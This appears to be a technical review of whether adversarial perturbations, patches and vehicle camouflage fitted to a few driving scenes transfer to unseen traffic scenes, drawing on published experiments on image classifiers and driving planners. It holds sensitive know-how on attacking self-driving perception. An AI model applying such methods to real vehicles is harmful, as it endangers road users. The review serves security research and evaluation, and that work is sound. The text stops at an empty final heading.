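# Whether adversarial perturbations fitted to a few driving scenes work in unseen traffic scenes

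## Perturbations, driving scenes and what it means to generalise

An adversarial perturbation is a change to what a camera records, computed to make a computer-vision model fail. The model may overlook a parked car, misread a sign or plan a path into the wrong lane, while a person looking at the same street sees an odd sticker or nothing unusual. Camera-based self-driving cars depend on such models to detect other road users. In newer designs, a single model takes in the images and outputs a planned path.

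Researchers compute a perturbation on a limited set of images. In driving studies this set can be very small, such as a few simulated routes or one recorded drive. A perturbation that makes the model fail on nearly all of those images threatens driving in general only if it also works on streets that were not used to compute it, which has to be tested separately.

### Noise, patches and textures

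Pixel noise changes every pixel in an image a little. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) used noise that people hardly notice to change the labels that image classifiers gave to most photographs. An attacker needs access to the digital image to add such noise, because nobody standing by a road can adjust each pixel in a passing car's camera. Object detectors, which locate things in an image as well as name them, also tend to resist tiny pixel changes better than classifiers do, according to *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026).

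A patch is a clearly visible pattern that fills a small flat area and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so someone can print it and put it up. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) placed a printed sticker on a table next to a banana. The classifier identified a banana with 97% confidence before the sticker was added and a toaster with 99% confidence afterwards. On a road, the flat area could be a sign, a billboard or the back of a truck.

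A texture covers the surface of a three-dimensional object, so the camera sees a different part of it from each side. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) 3D-printed a turtle with colouring computed to make a classifier label it a rifle. Of 100 photographs taken from many angles, the classifier labelled 82 "rifle" and two "turtle". In driving research the object is usually a car. Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RenderBender*, surveyed 28 works related to differentiable rendering, a way of drawing 3D scenes that lets researchers calculate how each surface colour affects a model's output. Textures were the most common target, with 15 works, one of which covered an Audi in scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator used often in this literature.

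Any of the three can be specific to one image or universal, meaning that one fixed perturbation works on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a universal perturbation v by the condition

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for images x drawn from a distribution μ,

where k(x) is the label the classifier gives to x, and 1 − δ is the share of images on which the label has to change. They trace the existence of such patterns to similarities in a classifier's decision boundaries around different images. The easily missed part of the definition is μ. They took it to be natural photographs of every sort. A perturbation could just as well be universal over all the images of one street and useless on the next street, and the word "universal" does not settle which. A printed patch or texture is fixed in any case, since it cannot change from one image to the next as the car moves. How widely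 it works is still an open question until someone measures it.

Fitting a perturbation means choosing a model and some images, then searching for the pattern that most increases the model's error on those images. The model itself does not change. The search is called a white-box attack if the researcher can see the model's internal workings, and a black-box attack otherwise. In driving work, the images come from a set of fitting scenes. The search uses only these scenes, so a pattern can count as a success even if it depends on one particular wall or the angle of the afternoon sun.

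### Frames, scenes, scenarios and logs

Inconsistent terminology makes it hard to tell how many streets a study covers. In *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*, Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues reviewed the existing definitions and found them often vague or even contradictory. They proposed defining a scene as a snapshot of the surroundings and a scenario as a sequence of scenes over time. ISO's international vocabulary for test scenarios, *Road vehicles* (2022), defines both terms in essentially the same way. The British standards body BSI (2023) also treats a scene as a snapshot, but it defines a scenario as a description of a driving situation, which is closer to a script than to a stretch of driving.

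A snapshot is too fine a unit for judging whether a perturbation generalises, because two snapshots taken half a second apart show the same street. The terms here are therefore these:

- A frame is a single camera image from a drive.
- A scene is a place with its surroundings as the camera sees it.
- A scenario is a stretch of driving with its own route, traffic and conditions, usually made of many frames.
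- A driving log is a recording of one real drive, from which researchers cut several test scenes.

A ten-minute log at two frames per second holds 1,200 frames, and it may pass through only a dozen places.

Published papers do not follow this scheme or any other consistently. In the widely used nuScenes dataset (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a "scene" is a 20-second clip. The use of "scenario" varies even more. The nuPlan dataset contains about 1,300 hours of real driving. *CarPLAN* (2026) describes it as spanning 75 scenario types, while *LHPF* (2024) describes "75 urban scenarios" and then tests on 1,090 scenarios of 15 seconds each. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built on 120 hours of nuPlan data, counts more than 100,000 scenarios and elsewhere calls them scenes, frames or samples. *Rethinking Closed-loop Planning Framework for Imitation-based Model Integrating Prediction and Planning*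 (2024) reports training on 1,500,000 scenarios, drawn at least one second apart.

The same recordings can therefore be counted as 75 scenarios, a hundred thousand, or a million and a half. The largest count is roughly one scenario for every three seconds of driving, so many neighbouring scenarios must show the same street with the same cars. This overlap is harmless for training a planner, but it matters a great deal when researchers fit a perturbation to some scenarios and test it on others, because the test scenarios may show the same place a few seconds later. Counts of logs, routes or locations are more informative, where a paper gives them.

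### Five kinds of transfer

A perturbation transfers if it still works when something about the test differs from the conditions of fitting. Several different things can differ.

| Transfer to | What is new in the test | What normally stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New views | Distance, angle or lighting | The place, the object and the model |
| New scenes | The place, its surroundings and traffic | The perturbation and the model |
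| New objects | The thing that carries the perturbation, such as another make of car | The pattern and the model |
| New models | The network under attack | The pattern, and often the images |
| The physical world | Print, real light and a real camera in place of a simulation | The pattern, and usually the model |

This report is about scene transfer, which is the effect of a fixed perturbation on held-out scenes when the attacked model is unchanged. Held-out scenes are those not used to fit the perturbation or choose its settings. The generalisation gap is the effect on the fitting scenes minus the effect on the held-out scenes. If a patch raises a model's failure rate by 60 percentage points on the fitting scenes and by 20 points on the held-out scenes, the gap is 40 points. A small gap does not necessarily mean that a perturbation is strong, since one with no effect on any scene also has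 a gap of zero.

Studies define "transferable" differently, so the word alone doesn't show what a study tested. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, use it only for perturbations that work on models other than the one used to make them, and call perturbations that work across images "universal". Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, apply "transferability" to new datasets as well as new models, and call an attack universal if it depends on neither a particular image nor a particular model. A perturbation that works on new images may work much less well on a new model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one perturbation on the classifier GoogLeNet, where it changed the labels of 78.9% of photographs it had not been fitted to. On another network, VGG-16, the same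 perturbation changed 39.2%.

New views are also commonly confused with new scenes, because most physical attacks use expectation over transformation. This technique, which Athalye and colleagues introduced, optimises a perturbation for its average effect over many simulated changes of view, such as rotation, distance, lighting and camera noise. The averaging does not by itself add new scenes, and in their 3D experiments the simulated background was a plain colour.

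Brown and colleagues did vary the scene when fitting their patch, averaging over a set of photographs as well as over the patch's positions and rotations. They write that the result can attack "any scene". They tested each patch size on 400 randomly chosen photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures of everyday things. This is good evidence that the patch transfers to new photographs of that sort, but it doesn't show how well a patch fitted to four streets would work on a fifth.

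Attacks can also become less effective when they move from simulation to print. Across 200 simulated objects, Athalye and colleagues got the wrong label they had chosen in 83.4% of views on average. For the two objects they printed, the rate was 82% for the turtle and 59% for a baseball. Two prints are too few for a general estimate, but they show how much the loss can vary between objects. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* also warns that camouflage learned in a simulator may work less well in real surroundings.

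Driving studies often change several of these things at once. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) assumes an attacker who fits a car's texture in CARLA against a known model, prints it, and puts it on a real vehicle, where it may have to fool a model the attacker has never had access to. A perturbation that works under all those changes is impressive, but if it fails, that test alone can't show whether the cause was the new street, the new model or the printing.

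### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test runs the model on recorded frames, so the model's output does not affect later frames. A researcher can insert a patch into each frame and record the path the model plans. In a closed-loop test, the model drives the car, so its output affects what the camera captures next. If the car swerves, the patch may fill half the view or disappear from it.

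Benchmarks range from open-loop to fully closed-loop. *NuPlan* (2021) sets out three increasingly difficult tasks. The first is open-loop. In the second, the planner steers a simulated car among vehicles that replay their recorded paths, and in the third, the other vehicles react. None of the tasks produces new camera images when the car leaves the recorded path, so nuPlan's closed-loop tasks cannot show how a patch would look from the new position. In the first version of NAVSIM, the model makes one plan from real camera images, and the benchmark simulates four seconds of driving along it, without feedback. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes this version as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based measures. It places the second version closer to closed-loop because the follow-up images depend on what the model did first, and it classes Bench2Drive, which runs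 in CARLA with reactive traffic, as fully closed-loop.

Closed-loop tests take far more computing time than open-loop tests, so it would be useful if open-loop results predicted closed-loop ones. For driving without any attack, the evidence that they do is mixed. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that most planners entered in the nuPlan competition did well open-loop, but that scores fell significantly in closed-loop tests. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for the same models on different tests. The distance between a model's planned path and the human driver's path had no significant rank correlation with its closed-loop driving score (−0.36, over seven models). NAVSIM's combined score had a much stronger correlation, at 0.90 over eight models. The correlation for its collision component alone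 was only 0.45, partly because all eight models scored close to the maximum on it.

Those samples are small, and they concern how models rank rather than how much a perturbation damages one model. They are still a reason to interpret open-loop tests with care. Wang and colleagues suggest that small errors can compound once the model is driving, in which case an open-loop test would understate the harm. The test would overstate it if the car recovered after one bad frame, which might also happen.

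### Measures of success

Attack success rate is the share of test cases that a study counts as failures under the perturbation, and studies define failure differently. Akhtar and Mian define a fooling rate as the percentage of images on which the model's label changes. Athalye and colleagues count a view only if the classifier gives it the specific wrong label they chose beforehand. A driving study may count missed cars, bad plans or crashes.

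The attack success rate includes failures that would have happened without the perturbation. Suppose a driving model fails in 85 of 100 difficult scenarios without a perturbation and in 90 with one. The attack success rate is 90%, but the attack gain, which is the failure rate with the perturbation minus the failure rate without it, is 5 percentage points.

Real figures can shift in the same way. When Athalye and colleagues rotated, rescaled and otherwise altered 1,000 ordinary photographs, the classifier was right 70.0% of the time without adversarial perturbations and 0.9% of the time with them. Counting every wrong label as a success gives a success rate of 99.1% and a gain of 69.1 points. Counting only the chosen wrong label gives a success rate of 96.4%, nearly all of it gain, because the classifier gave the unperturbed photographs that label only 0.01% of the time.

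It also helps to test a pattern that nobody optimised. Brown and colleagues used a picture of an ordinary toaster as their control, and it fooled the classifiers far less often than the computed patches did. *Off the Rails* (2026), a study of patches against four driving planners on NAVSIM data, tested a patch with a random texture. Against one planner, the patch had a 100% attack success rate but did not change the collision rate, a result the study calls spurious.

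Collision rate is the share of test scenarios in which the car hits something. It is closer to what matters on a road, but it too depends on the test's rules. NAVSIM ignores some collisions that are not the tested car's fault, for example when that car is standing still, and *LHPF* leaves out collisions that others start. This is sensible when the surrounding traffic replays a recording, because a recorded car cannot brake to avoid the tested car and may drive straight into it. The rate also depends on the length of the test, since a crash in the fifth second does not count if the plan covers only four.

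The usual measure for detectors is average precision. Precision is the share of reported objects that are really there, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting less confident reports raises recall and tends to lower precision. Average precision summarises precision over the whole range of recall, and a perfect score is 1. A report counts as correct only if it matches a real object. Many benchmarks require the reported and real boxes to overlap enough, whereas nuScenes uses the distance between their centres, as *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains. Averaging over the object classes gives the mean average precision, or mAP. An attack shows up as a fall in mAP. Because mAP pools detections from the whole test set, the same fall can come from a total failure in a few scenes or a slight loss in all of them.

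## Why a perturbation fitted to a few images can work or fail on others

A perturbation usually has less effect on held-out scenes than on the scenes it was fitted to, and part of the reason is unrelated to neural networks.

### The fitted average and the true one

Let e(δ, s) be the effect of a perturbation δ on a scene s, for example the rise in the model's error. The quantity of interest is the expected effect

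F(δ) = E[ e(δ, s) ], for scenes s drawn from a distribution D,

where D might be daytime streets in one city, or something much broader. Nobody can compute F exactly. The search works with the average over n fitting scenes instead,

Fₙ(δ) = (1/n) × [ e(δ, s₁) + … + e(δ, sₙ) ],

and returns δₙ, the perturbation with the highest Fₙ it can find. In these terms the generalisation gap is Fₙ(δₙ) − F(δₙ), and a test on held-out scenes estimates the second term.

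If someone picked a perturbation before drawing the scenes, its two averages would differ only by chance, in either direction. Picking the best performer on the sample tilts the comparison. Let δ* be the perturbation that is truly best over all scenes. On the sample, δₙ scores at least as well as δ*, because the search selected it for that. Over all scenes, δₙ does no better than δ*. Averaged over many possible samples, this gives

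E[ Fₙ(δₙ) ] ≥ F(δ*) ≥ E[ F(δₙ) ].

A perturbation's score on the images it was fitted to is too high on average, and the perturbation is also weaker than the best one available. The gap between its scores on fitted and unseen images includes both effects.

This is a standard result in the theory of optimising over samples. *Probing-Enhanced Stochastic Programming* (2024), which is not about attacks, also shows that the left-hand term falls as n grows. The fall can be slow, and *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) found in numerical experiments that the optimism could still be significant at large sample sizes. According to *Bounding Optimality Gap in Stochastic Optimization via Bagging* (2018), the optimism can shrink at a rate arbitrarily close to 1/√n, and at that rate halving it takes four times as many scenes.

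A perturbation is more likely to succeed by luck on the scenes used to fit it when those scenes are few or the search covers many candidates. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 candidate patterns, and each works on a random half of all scenes. With four fitting scenes, about 62 candidates will work on all four by luck. The researcher picks one of them and records 100% success, while its true rate is 50%. With 20 scenes, the luckiest candidate probably works on about 17, which is 35 points above its true rate. With 1,000 scenes, the gap is about 5 points. More candidates widen the gap, and with a million, at least one would more likely than not work on all 20 scenes.

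A perturbation for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 150,528 adjustable values. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017), a study of models that label every pixel of an image, says that having so many adjustable values makes overfitting likely. The study reduced the number by repeating a smaller pattern across the image, but the quality of the perturbation still depended "crucially" on the number of training images.

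A perturbation fitted to enough images can fool a classifier almost as often on new images as on the ones it was fitted to. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fitted perturbations to 10,000 photographs and tested them on those and on 50,000 others. In twelve comparisons across six classifiers, the fooling rate was never more than 2.4 percentage points higher on the photographs used for fitting than on the others.

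The inequalities assume that the search finds the true maximum, but real searches only approximate it. The estimates of how the gap shrinks also assume that the images are drawn independently. Neighbouring frames of one drive are not independent, so the effective n is closer to the number of distinct scenes than to the number of frames.

### Boundaries that bend in shared directions

The toy case is too pessimistic in one respect, because its candidates have nothing in common from scene to scene. If a classifier has the same weakness on most images, a search using only a few of them can find it. Researchers have published several accounts of what that weakness is.

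The geometric account treats each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. A decision boundary is the surface where the classifier switches from one label to another, and the smallest perturbation that fools it on a given image moves that image straight across the nearest boundary. If these smallest perturbations pointed in unrelated directions for different images, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise that fools the classifier equally often. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated that this noise would need a length of about 20,000, at least ten times that of their universal perturbation. The universal perturbation fooled the classifier CaffeNet on 85% of images, while random noise of the same size fooled it on 10%.

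They then collected the shortest pushes for many images and found that most lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of images not used to find them. They offered these shared directions as the reason a perturbation fitted to very few images can work on new ones.

In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) worked out the theory for two kinds of decision boundary. If the boundary is locally flat and the smallest changes that fool the classifier lie within m shared dimensions, then there is a single direction that fools it on most images with a perturbation of length of order √m. Random noise needs a length of order √d, where d is the number of pixel values. For deep networks, however, m is usually larger than the number of classes, and the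 bound becomes too loose to explain how small the working perturbations are, so the shared dimensions are only part of the reason they work.

The second theorem covers curved boundaries. If the boundary bends towards the images, a push reaches it sooner. The theorem requires that it bends this way for most images along most directions of some shared m-dimensional subspace. A universal perturbation then exists with a length of roughly

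1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ,

where κ measures how sharply the boundary bends.

To test this, they took LeNet, a small network trained on the ten-class image set CIFAR-10, and used 100 training images to find the directions in which its decision boundary bends most. The boundary also bent in these directions around validation images. Random patterns drawn from these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images. The 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to fool it about as often. Patterns drawn from the flat model's directions fooled the network on fewer images.

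On this account, fitting the perturbation takes only enough images to locate the shared directions, and more images after that add little. The theorems do not cover how varied the images must be, so directions found from a hundred images of one street might not work elsewhere.

*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) challenges the curvature explanation. It fitted flat surfaces to the boundaries between pairs of digits in a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, and found that the boundaries were largely linear. It also reports a case in which the image-specific perturbations did not lie in a small subspace. These findings suggest that a universal perturbation can exist without curved boundaries, but they don't refute the curvature result, because classifying digits is a much simpler task than classifying photographs.

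### Directions that a network amplifies

*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) studies how perturbations affect the layers inside a network rather than its final decision. A small perturbation δ changes a layer's output by approximately J(x)δ, where the Jacobian matrix J(x) describes how that output responds to small changes in the image x. Perturbations of the same size can have much larger effects in some directions than in others, and the dominant singular vector of J(x) is the direction with the largest effect. Calculating one such direction for many images together gives a candidate universal perturbation.

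The best patterns fitted to 64 photographs and tested on 50,000 had fooling rates of 60% on the classifier VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. On VGG-19, as few as 16 photographs gave 56%, and adding more made little difference. With 128 photographs, the 2016 algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached only about 20%. The number of images needed therefore depends partly on the search method. When a perturbation fitted to a few scenes fails elsewhere, a better method might have succeeded with the same scenes.

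One would expect the early plateau if different images share their dominant directions. The patterns looked like edges, and Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that they interfere with edge detection, which networks need for any image. However, a layer that amplified more did not always yield a better attack. In VGG-16, one layer had nearly twice the amplification of another, but its fooling rate was 39%, compared with 52% for the other. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extended the approach to perturbations that change only some of the pixels, again using an average over a batch of images in place of the expectation.

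### Features that belong to one image

A third line of work examines what information a perturbation contains. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared universal perturbations with ones fitted to a single image. They designed both kinds to produce a chosen wrong label, such as "bird". When magnified, the universal perturbations contained recognisable pieces of the target, such as a bird's head, while the image-specific ones looked like noise to a person.

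Their main experiment measured how much a classifier could learn from the perturbations alone. They added "bird" perturbations to random images and relabelled those images "bird", did the same for nine other classes, and trained a new classifier on the result. The images' original content was unrelated to the new labels, so the classifier could learn anything useful only from the perturbations. On ordinary photographs, the classifier trained on image-specific perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy and the one trained on universal perturbations reached 23.2%, compared with 10% for guessing.

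Park and colleagues then varied the number of images used to fit each perturbation. The accuracy was 74.5% for one image and between 57% and 62% for two to eight. It fell to 34.3% for 16 and 21.8% for 32, and was 19.1% for 256. Recognisable shapes became obvious only from about 64 images. Fitting to several images at once changes the kind of pattern the search finds, rather than just dividing the permitted size of the perturbation between them. If two images simply got half each, a half-size perturbation fitted to one image should give about the same accuracy as a full-size one fitted to two, but the half-size one gave 76.6% and the full-size one 57.1%.

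This suggests that a perturbation fitted to a few images still relies partly on image-specific cues, and that eliminating them takes dozens of images. The evidence is indirect because the experiment measured what a new classifier could learn, not how often each perturbation fooled the original classifier on new images. The experiment also used only ten classes and one main network.

Other work on features suggests that a few images should be enough to fit a perturbation. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes an analysis by Chaoning Zhang and colleagues of how a classifier responds to a universal perturbation, a clean image and the two combined. The combined response correlated strongly with the response to the perturbation and only weakly with the response to the image, which suggests that the choice of image matters little. Experiments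 that vary the number of images also disagree. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) found little loss of effectiveness even with 100 images, whereas *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) found a marked improvement once there were more images than classes.

### When gradients disagree

A gradient shows how to change each pixel value to raise the model's error. Each image has its own gradient, and the search for a perturbation follows their average. The parts of the gradients that are similar across images remain in the average and point towards a shared weakness. The parts specific to individual images mostly cancel out in a large sample but not in a small one, so a perturbation fitted to a few images also follows those parts.

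This can make results unstable in two easily confused ways. The first is noise during the search. Most methods use a small batch of images for each step, so the search direction varies from step to step even when thousands of images are available. The second is dependence on the sample. With only four scenes, the search can use all of them at every step, which removes the batch noise, but its result can still be quite different from the one another four scenes would have produced. *Bounding Optimality Gap in Stochastic Optimization via Bagging* describes a "jumping" behaviour of this kind, in which a problem has several nearly optimal solutions and the one selected depends on the sample.

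A perturbation may still work on unseen scenes even if its pattern changes from one fit to the next. In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained several perturbations for one network by shuffling the same images, and they called the results diverse because the patterns hardly overlapped pixel by pixel. Park and colleagues doubt that this comparison is informative, since their own repeated runs gave patterns that looked alike. A test of scene transfer should measure whether the effect on held-out scenes changes from one sample to the next.

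Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, found that when the search for a perturbation used small batches of images, successive gradients pointed in poorly matching directions. Many methods make this worse by keeping only the sign of each gradient value. Values of 0.70 at one step and −0.01 at the next then cancel exactly, although their sum is clearly positive. Larger batches gave steadier gradients and better results up to a point, after which results on new images got worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to sharp optima, meaning perturbations that score well on the fitting images but lose much of their effect when the images change slightly. Their method combines the gradients from many small batches before changing the perturbation, which is meant to keep the search steady without settling on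 a sharp optimum.

### 500 images against 10,000

Liu and colleagues fitted perturbations to 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of the 1,000 categories, and separately to 500 random ones. They tested the perturbations on 50,000 other photographs. The table gives fooling rates in per cent on the classifier used for fitting. "Standard" is the ordinary small-batch search from *Universal Adversarial Training*.

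| Classifier | Standard, 500 images | Standard, 10,000 | Aggregation, 500 images | Aggregation, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.4 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 97.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 41.7 | 90.7 | 68.3 | 90.6 |
| VGG-16 | 81.7 | 93.5 | 89.8 | 98.0 |
| VGG-19 | 75.7 | 92.9 | 88.7 | 97.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 23.4 | 90.8 | 52.1 | 93.2 |
| Average | 63.0 | 92.8 | 78.6 | 95.3 |

Aggregation improves the average by almost 16 points with 500 images, but by only 2.5 with 10,000. Liu and colleagues fairly describe their 500-image results on AlexNet and the two VGG networks as close to their 10,000-image results. But with 500 images, results fall by 22 points on GoogLeNet and 41 on ResNet-152, so the number of images needed depends on the classifier, even for one method on one dataset.

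Zhang, Xu and colleagues narrowed the difference further in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025). Their method fits the perturbation against slightly altered versions of the model and the images, chosen to make the model more certain of its original answers. A perturbation that still works on these versions is less likely to depend on the details of one model or picture. In tests on the original classifier, the fooling rate averaged 92.3% with 500 images and 95.9% with 10,000. On ResNet-152 it was 83.9% with 500 images.

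That study's main result is an average gain of 12.1 points over gradient aggregation with 500 images. This average includes tests on the fitted classifier and four others, so it reflects transfer to new models as well as new images. On the fitted classifier alone, which is closer to scene transfer, the average gain is 14.4 points.

Both studies also report that beyond a certain number of images, adding more stopped helping. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the curves average over five classifiers, and the perturbation was fitted to only one of them. For aggregation on VGG-16 with 10,000 images, the fooling rate was 98% on VGG-16 but 68% on average over all five. More images can hardly improve the 98%, and the change of model may be what limits the average.

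It's also hard to say how much of the loss at 500 images is overfitting, because neither study's tables give the fooling rate on the fitting images, which is needed to calculate the generalisation gap. Both studies describe a fixed number of passes through the images. If that also applied to the small sets, the search adjusted the pattern only a twentieth as many times, and some of the weak results may come from stopping too early. Zhang and colleagues' results for ResNet-152 make this plausible. With 500 images, the standard search reached a fooling rate of 18.9%, while AT-UAP, an earlier method that also adjusts the fitting images, reached 80.5%. Five hundred images were evidently enough to fit a strong universal perturbation, but the standard search did not find one.

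Perturbations fitted to few images may also give unstable results. Zhang and colleagues reran the standard search, and their figures differ from those of Liu and colleagues by 1.2 points on average with 10,000 images and by 8 points with 500. The sample of images could explain this, but so could the somewhat different settings the two teams used. A direct test would repeat the fit on many separate draws of 500 images and report the spread, but neither team's tables include one.

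### Which of these ideas have met driving data

Driving research has adopted the first idea, averaging over scenes. *Off the Rails* optimizes a single perturbation for its average effect over N driving scenes and proves, under smoothness assumptions, that the search converges. The proof covers only the average over those N scenes, so it doesn't guarantee that the perturbation will work on any other street. The segmentation study also used street scenes, from the Cityscapes dataset, so its warning about overfitting is more relevant to driving than the ImageNet results are.

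The three accounts of why universal perturbations exist rest on experiments with ImageNet photographs, CIFAR-10 pictures and handwritten digits, and both gradient studies used ImageNet. Some of the reasoning may not carry over to driving. The singular-vector argument relies on an approximation that holds for small changes, but a patch completely replaces the pixels it covers. The boundary theorems are about a label that switches, whereas a driving planner outputs a path that can shift by any amount.

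Frames from one drive are also much less varied than random photographs from ImageNet. Park and colleagues tested an extreme case of low variety by fitting perturbations to many altered copies of a single image. These perturbations still worked on other images, but less well than perturbations fitted to a set of different images.

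## Image-classification experiments that vary the number of training images

The most direct evidence on how many images are needed to fit a universal perturbation comes from experiments on classifiers of ordinary photographs. From 2016 to 2023, several teams fitted perturbations to image sets of different sizes and measured how often each one fooled a classifier on new images. Some perturbations fitted to only 16 or 32 images fooled the classifier on more than half of the new images, while others had to be fitted to thousands to do so.

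### The first curve

Each of these studies sets a perturbation budget, which limits how much the perturbation may change an image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used two budgets. One let each pixel value change by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The other limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to 2,000, compared with about 50,000 for a typical photograph.

"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" reports an experiment that varied the number of images used to fit a perturbation for GoogLeNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. With 500 images, which can cover at most half of the classes, the perturbation changed the labels of more than 30% of 50,000 validation photographs. With roughly 3,000 images, it changed about 60%, according to Khrulkov and Oseledets. With 10,000 images, or ten per class on average, it changed 79% or 82%, depending on how the perturbation's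 size was limited.

Later experiments found the same upward trend. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, reran the same method on three networks with 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 images, and the fooling rate rose at every step on all three. *NAG* (2017), which trains a second network to produce the perturbations, also reports that fooling rates on ResNet-152 rise with more images, using equal numbers from each class.

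The original curve shows the fooling rate only on new photographs, so it doesn't show whether the 500-image perturbation fooled most of its fitting images but failed to generalise, or was weak on both sets. The first is more likely, because the method keeps adjusting the perturbation until it fools a chosen share of the fitting images.

### Studies in which the number mattered a lot

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, trained a network that turns random numbers into perturbations. They attacked a ResNet-101 classifier on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Trained on 50 images, five from each class, their network produced perturbations that fooled the classifier on 17.1% of validation images. The rate was 80.2% with 10,000 training images and 85.1%, their main result, with the full set of 50,000.

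Even the 17.1% overstates the attack's effect with 50 images, because Hayes and Danezis counted every wrong answer and the classifier gets about 6% of unperturbed images wrong. The attack therefore adds only about 11 percentage points. They write that they found no significant difference between using many samples and few. That may be fair for the range from 10,000 to 50,000 images, where the gain is about five points, but their results with fewer images contradict it.

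*Universal Adversarial Training* found that an attack on Inception-V3 became much stronger once the perturbation was fitted to more than 1,000 images, the number of ImageNet classes. Inception-V3 classifies 78% of unperturbed ImageNet photographs correctly. The search made more passes over the small image sets than over the large ones, so it processed a broadly similar number of images in total for each set. Stopping the search too early is therefore unlikely to explain the weak results with 500 images.

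Another experiment in the same paper, on capping the influence of any single image, was repeated with five random subsets of the data. The paper doesn't state whether the sample-size curve also used five subsets, so the curve is weak evidence of how much the result depends on which images are drawn.

### Studies in which a few images were enough

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, assumed an attacker who sees only the classifier's label for each image. They fitted perturbations to 32, 64, 128 and 256 ImageNet photographs, all with different labels, and tested them on 10,000 others. With 32 photographs, the perturbation fooled VGG-16 on more than half of the new ones. The paper introduces this figure with "we hypothesize", although it seems to be a measurement, so it is best treated as approximate. Using more photographs raised the fooling rate,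 which reached 77.4% with 500.

In *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020) combined pixel noise with a slight warp, which shifts parts of the image by a fraction of a pixel. They attacked GoogLeNet, the network used for the original curve, and tested on 50,000 photographs. When fitted to 500 images, the combination fooled the network on over 60% of the photographs, about twice the original figure. With 1,000 images, it fooled the network on about 80%. Their noise-only version needed 4,000 images to do as well.

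*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) draws the strongest conclusion, that universal perturbations depend much more on the model than on the data. It found that sample size had little effect on attacks against ResNet-50, even with 100 images. Part of this evidence comes from training a generator that makes a new perturbation for each photograph, which a printed patch could not do. The rest comes from fitting one fixed pattern, and the study reports that the number of images hardly affected that approach either.

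The table lists the main results. Budgets are on the scale from 0 to 255, and "length" means the overall length of the perturbation.

| Study | Model and images | Budget | Fitting images | Result on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 10 per value, or length 2,000 | 500 | Over 30% |
| | | | 10,000 | 79% or 82% |
| Khrulkov and Oseledets | VGG-19, ImageNet | 10 per value | 16 | 56%, levelling off near 63% with more images |
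| Hayes and Danezis | ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | About 10 per value | 50 | 17.1% |
| | | | 10,000 | 80.2% |
| Zhang, Ruan and colleagues | GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 7.7 per value, plus warp | 500 | Over 60% |
| | | | 1,000 | About 80% |
| | | 10.2 per value, no warp | 4,000 | About 80% |
| | | 10.2 per value, plus warp | 1,000 | Over 95% |
| Wu and colleagues | VGG-16, ImageNet | Length of about 4,000 | 32 | Over 50% |
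| | | | 500 | 77.4% |
| *Universal Adversarial Training* | Inception-V3, ImageNet | 10 per value | Over 1,000 | Much stronger than with fewer images (shown as a curve) |
| *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10 per value | 100 | Little weaker than with more images (shown as a curve) |
| | | | 20,000 | 91.8% (one fixed pattern) |

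### Why the answers differ

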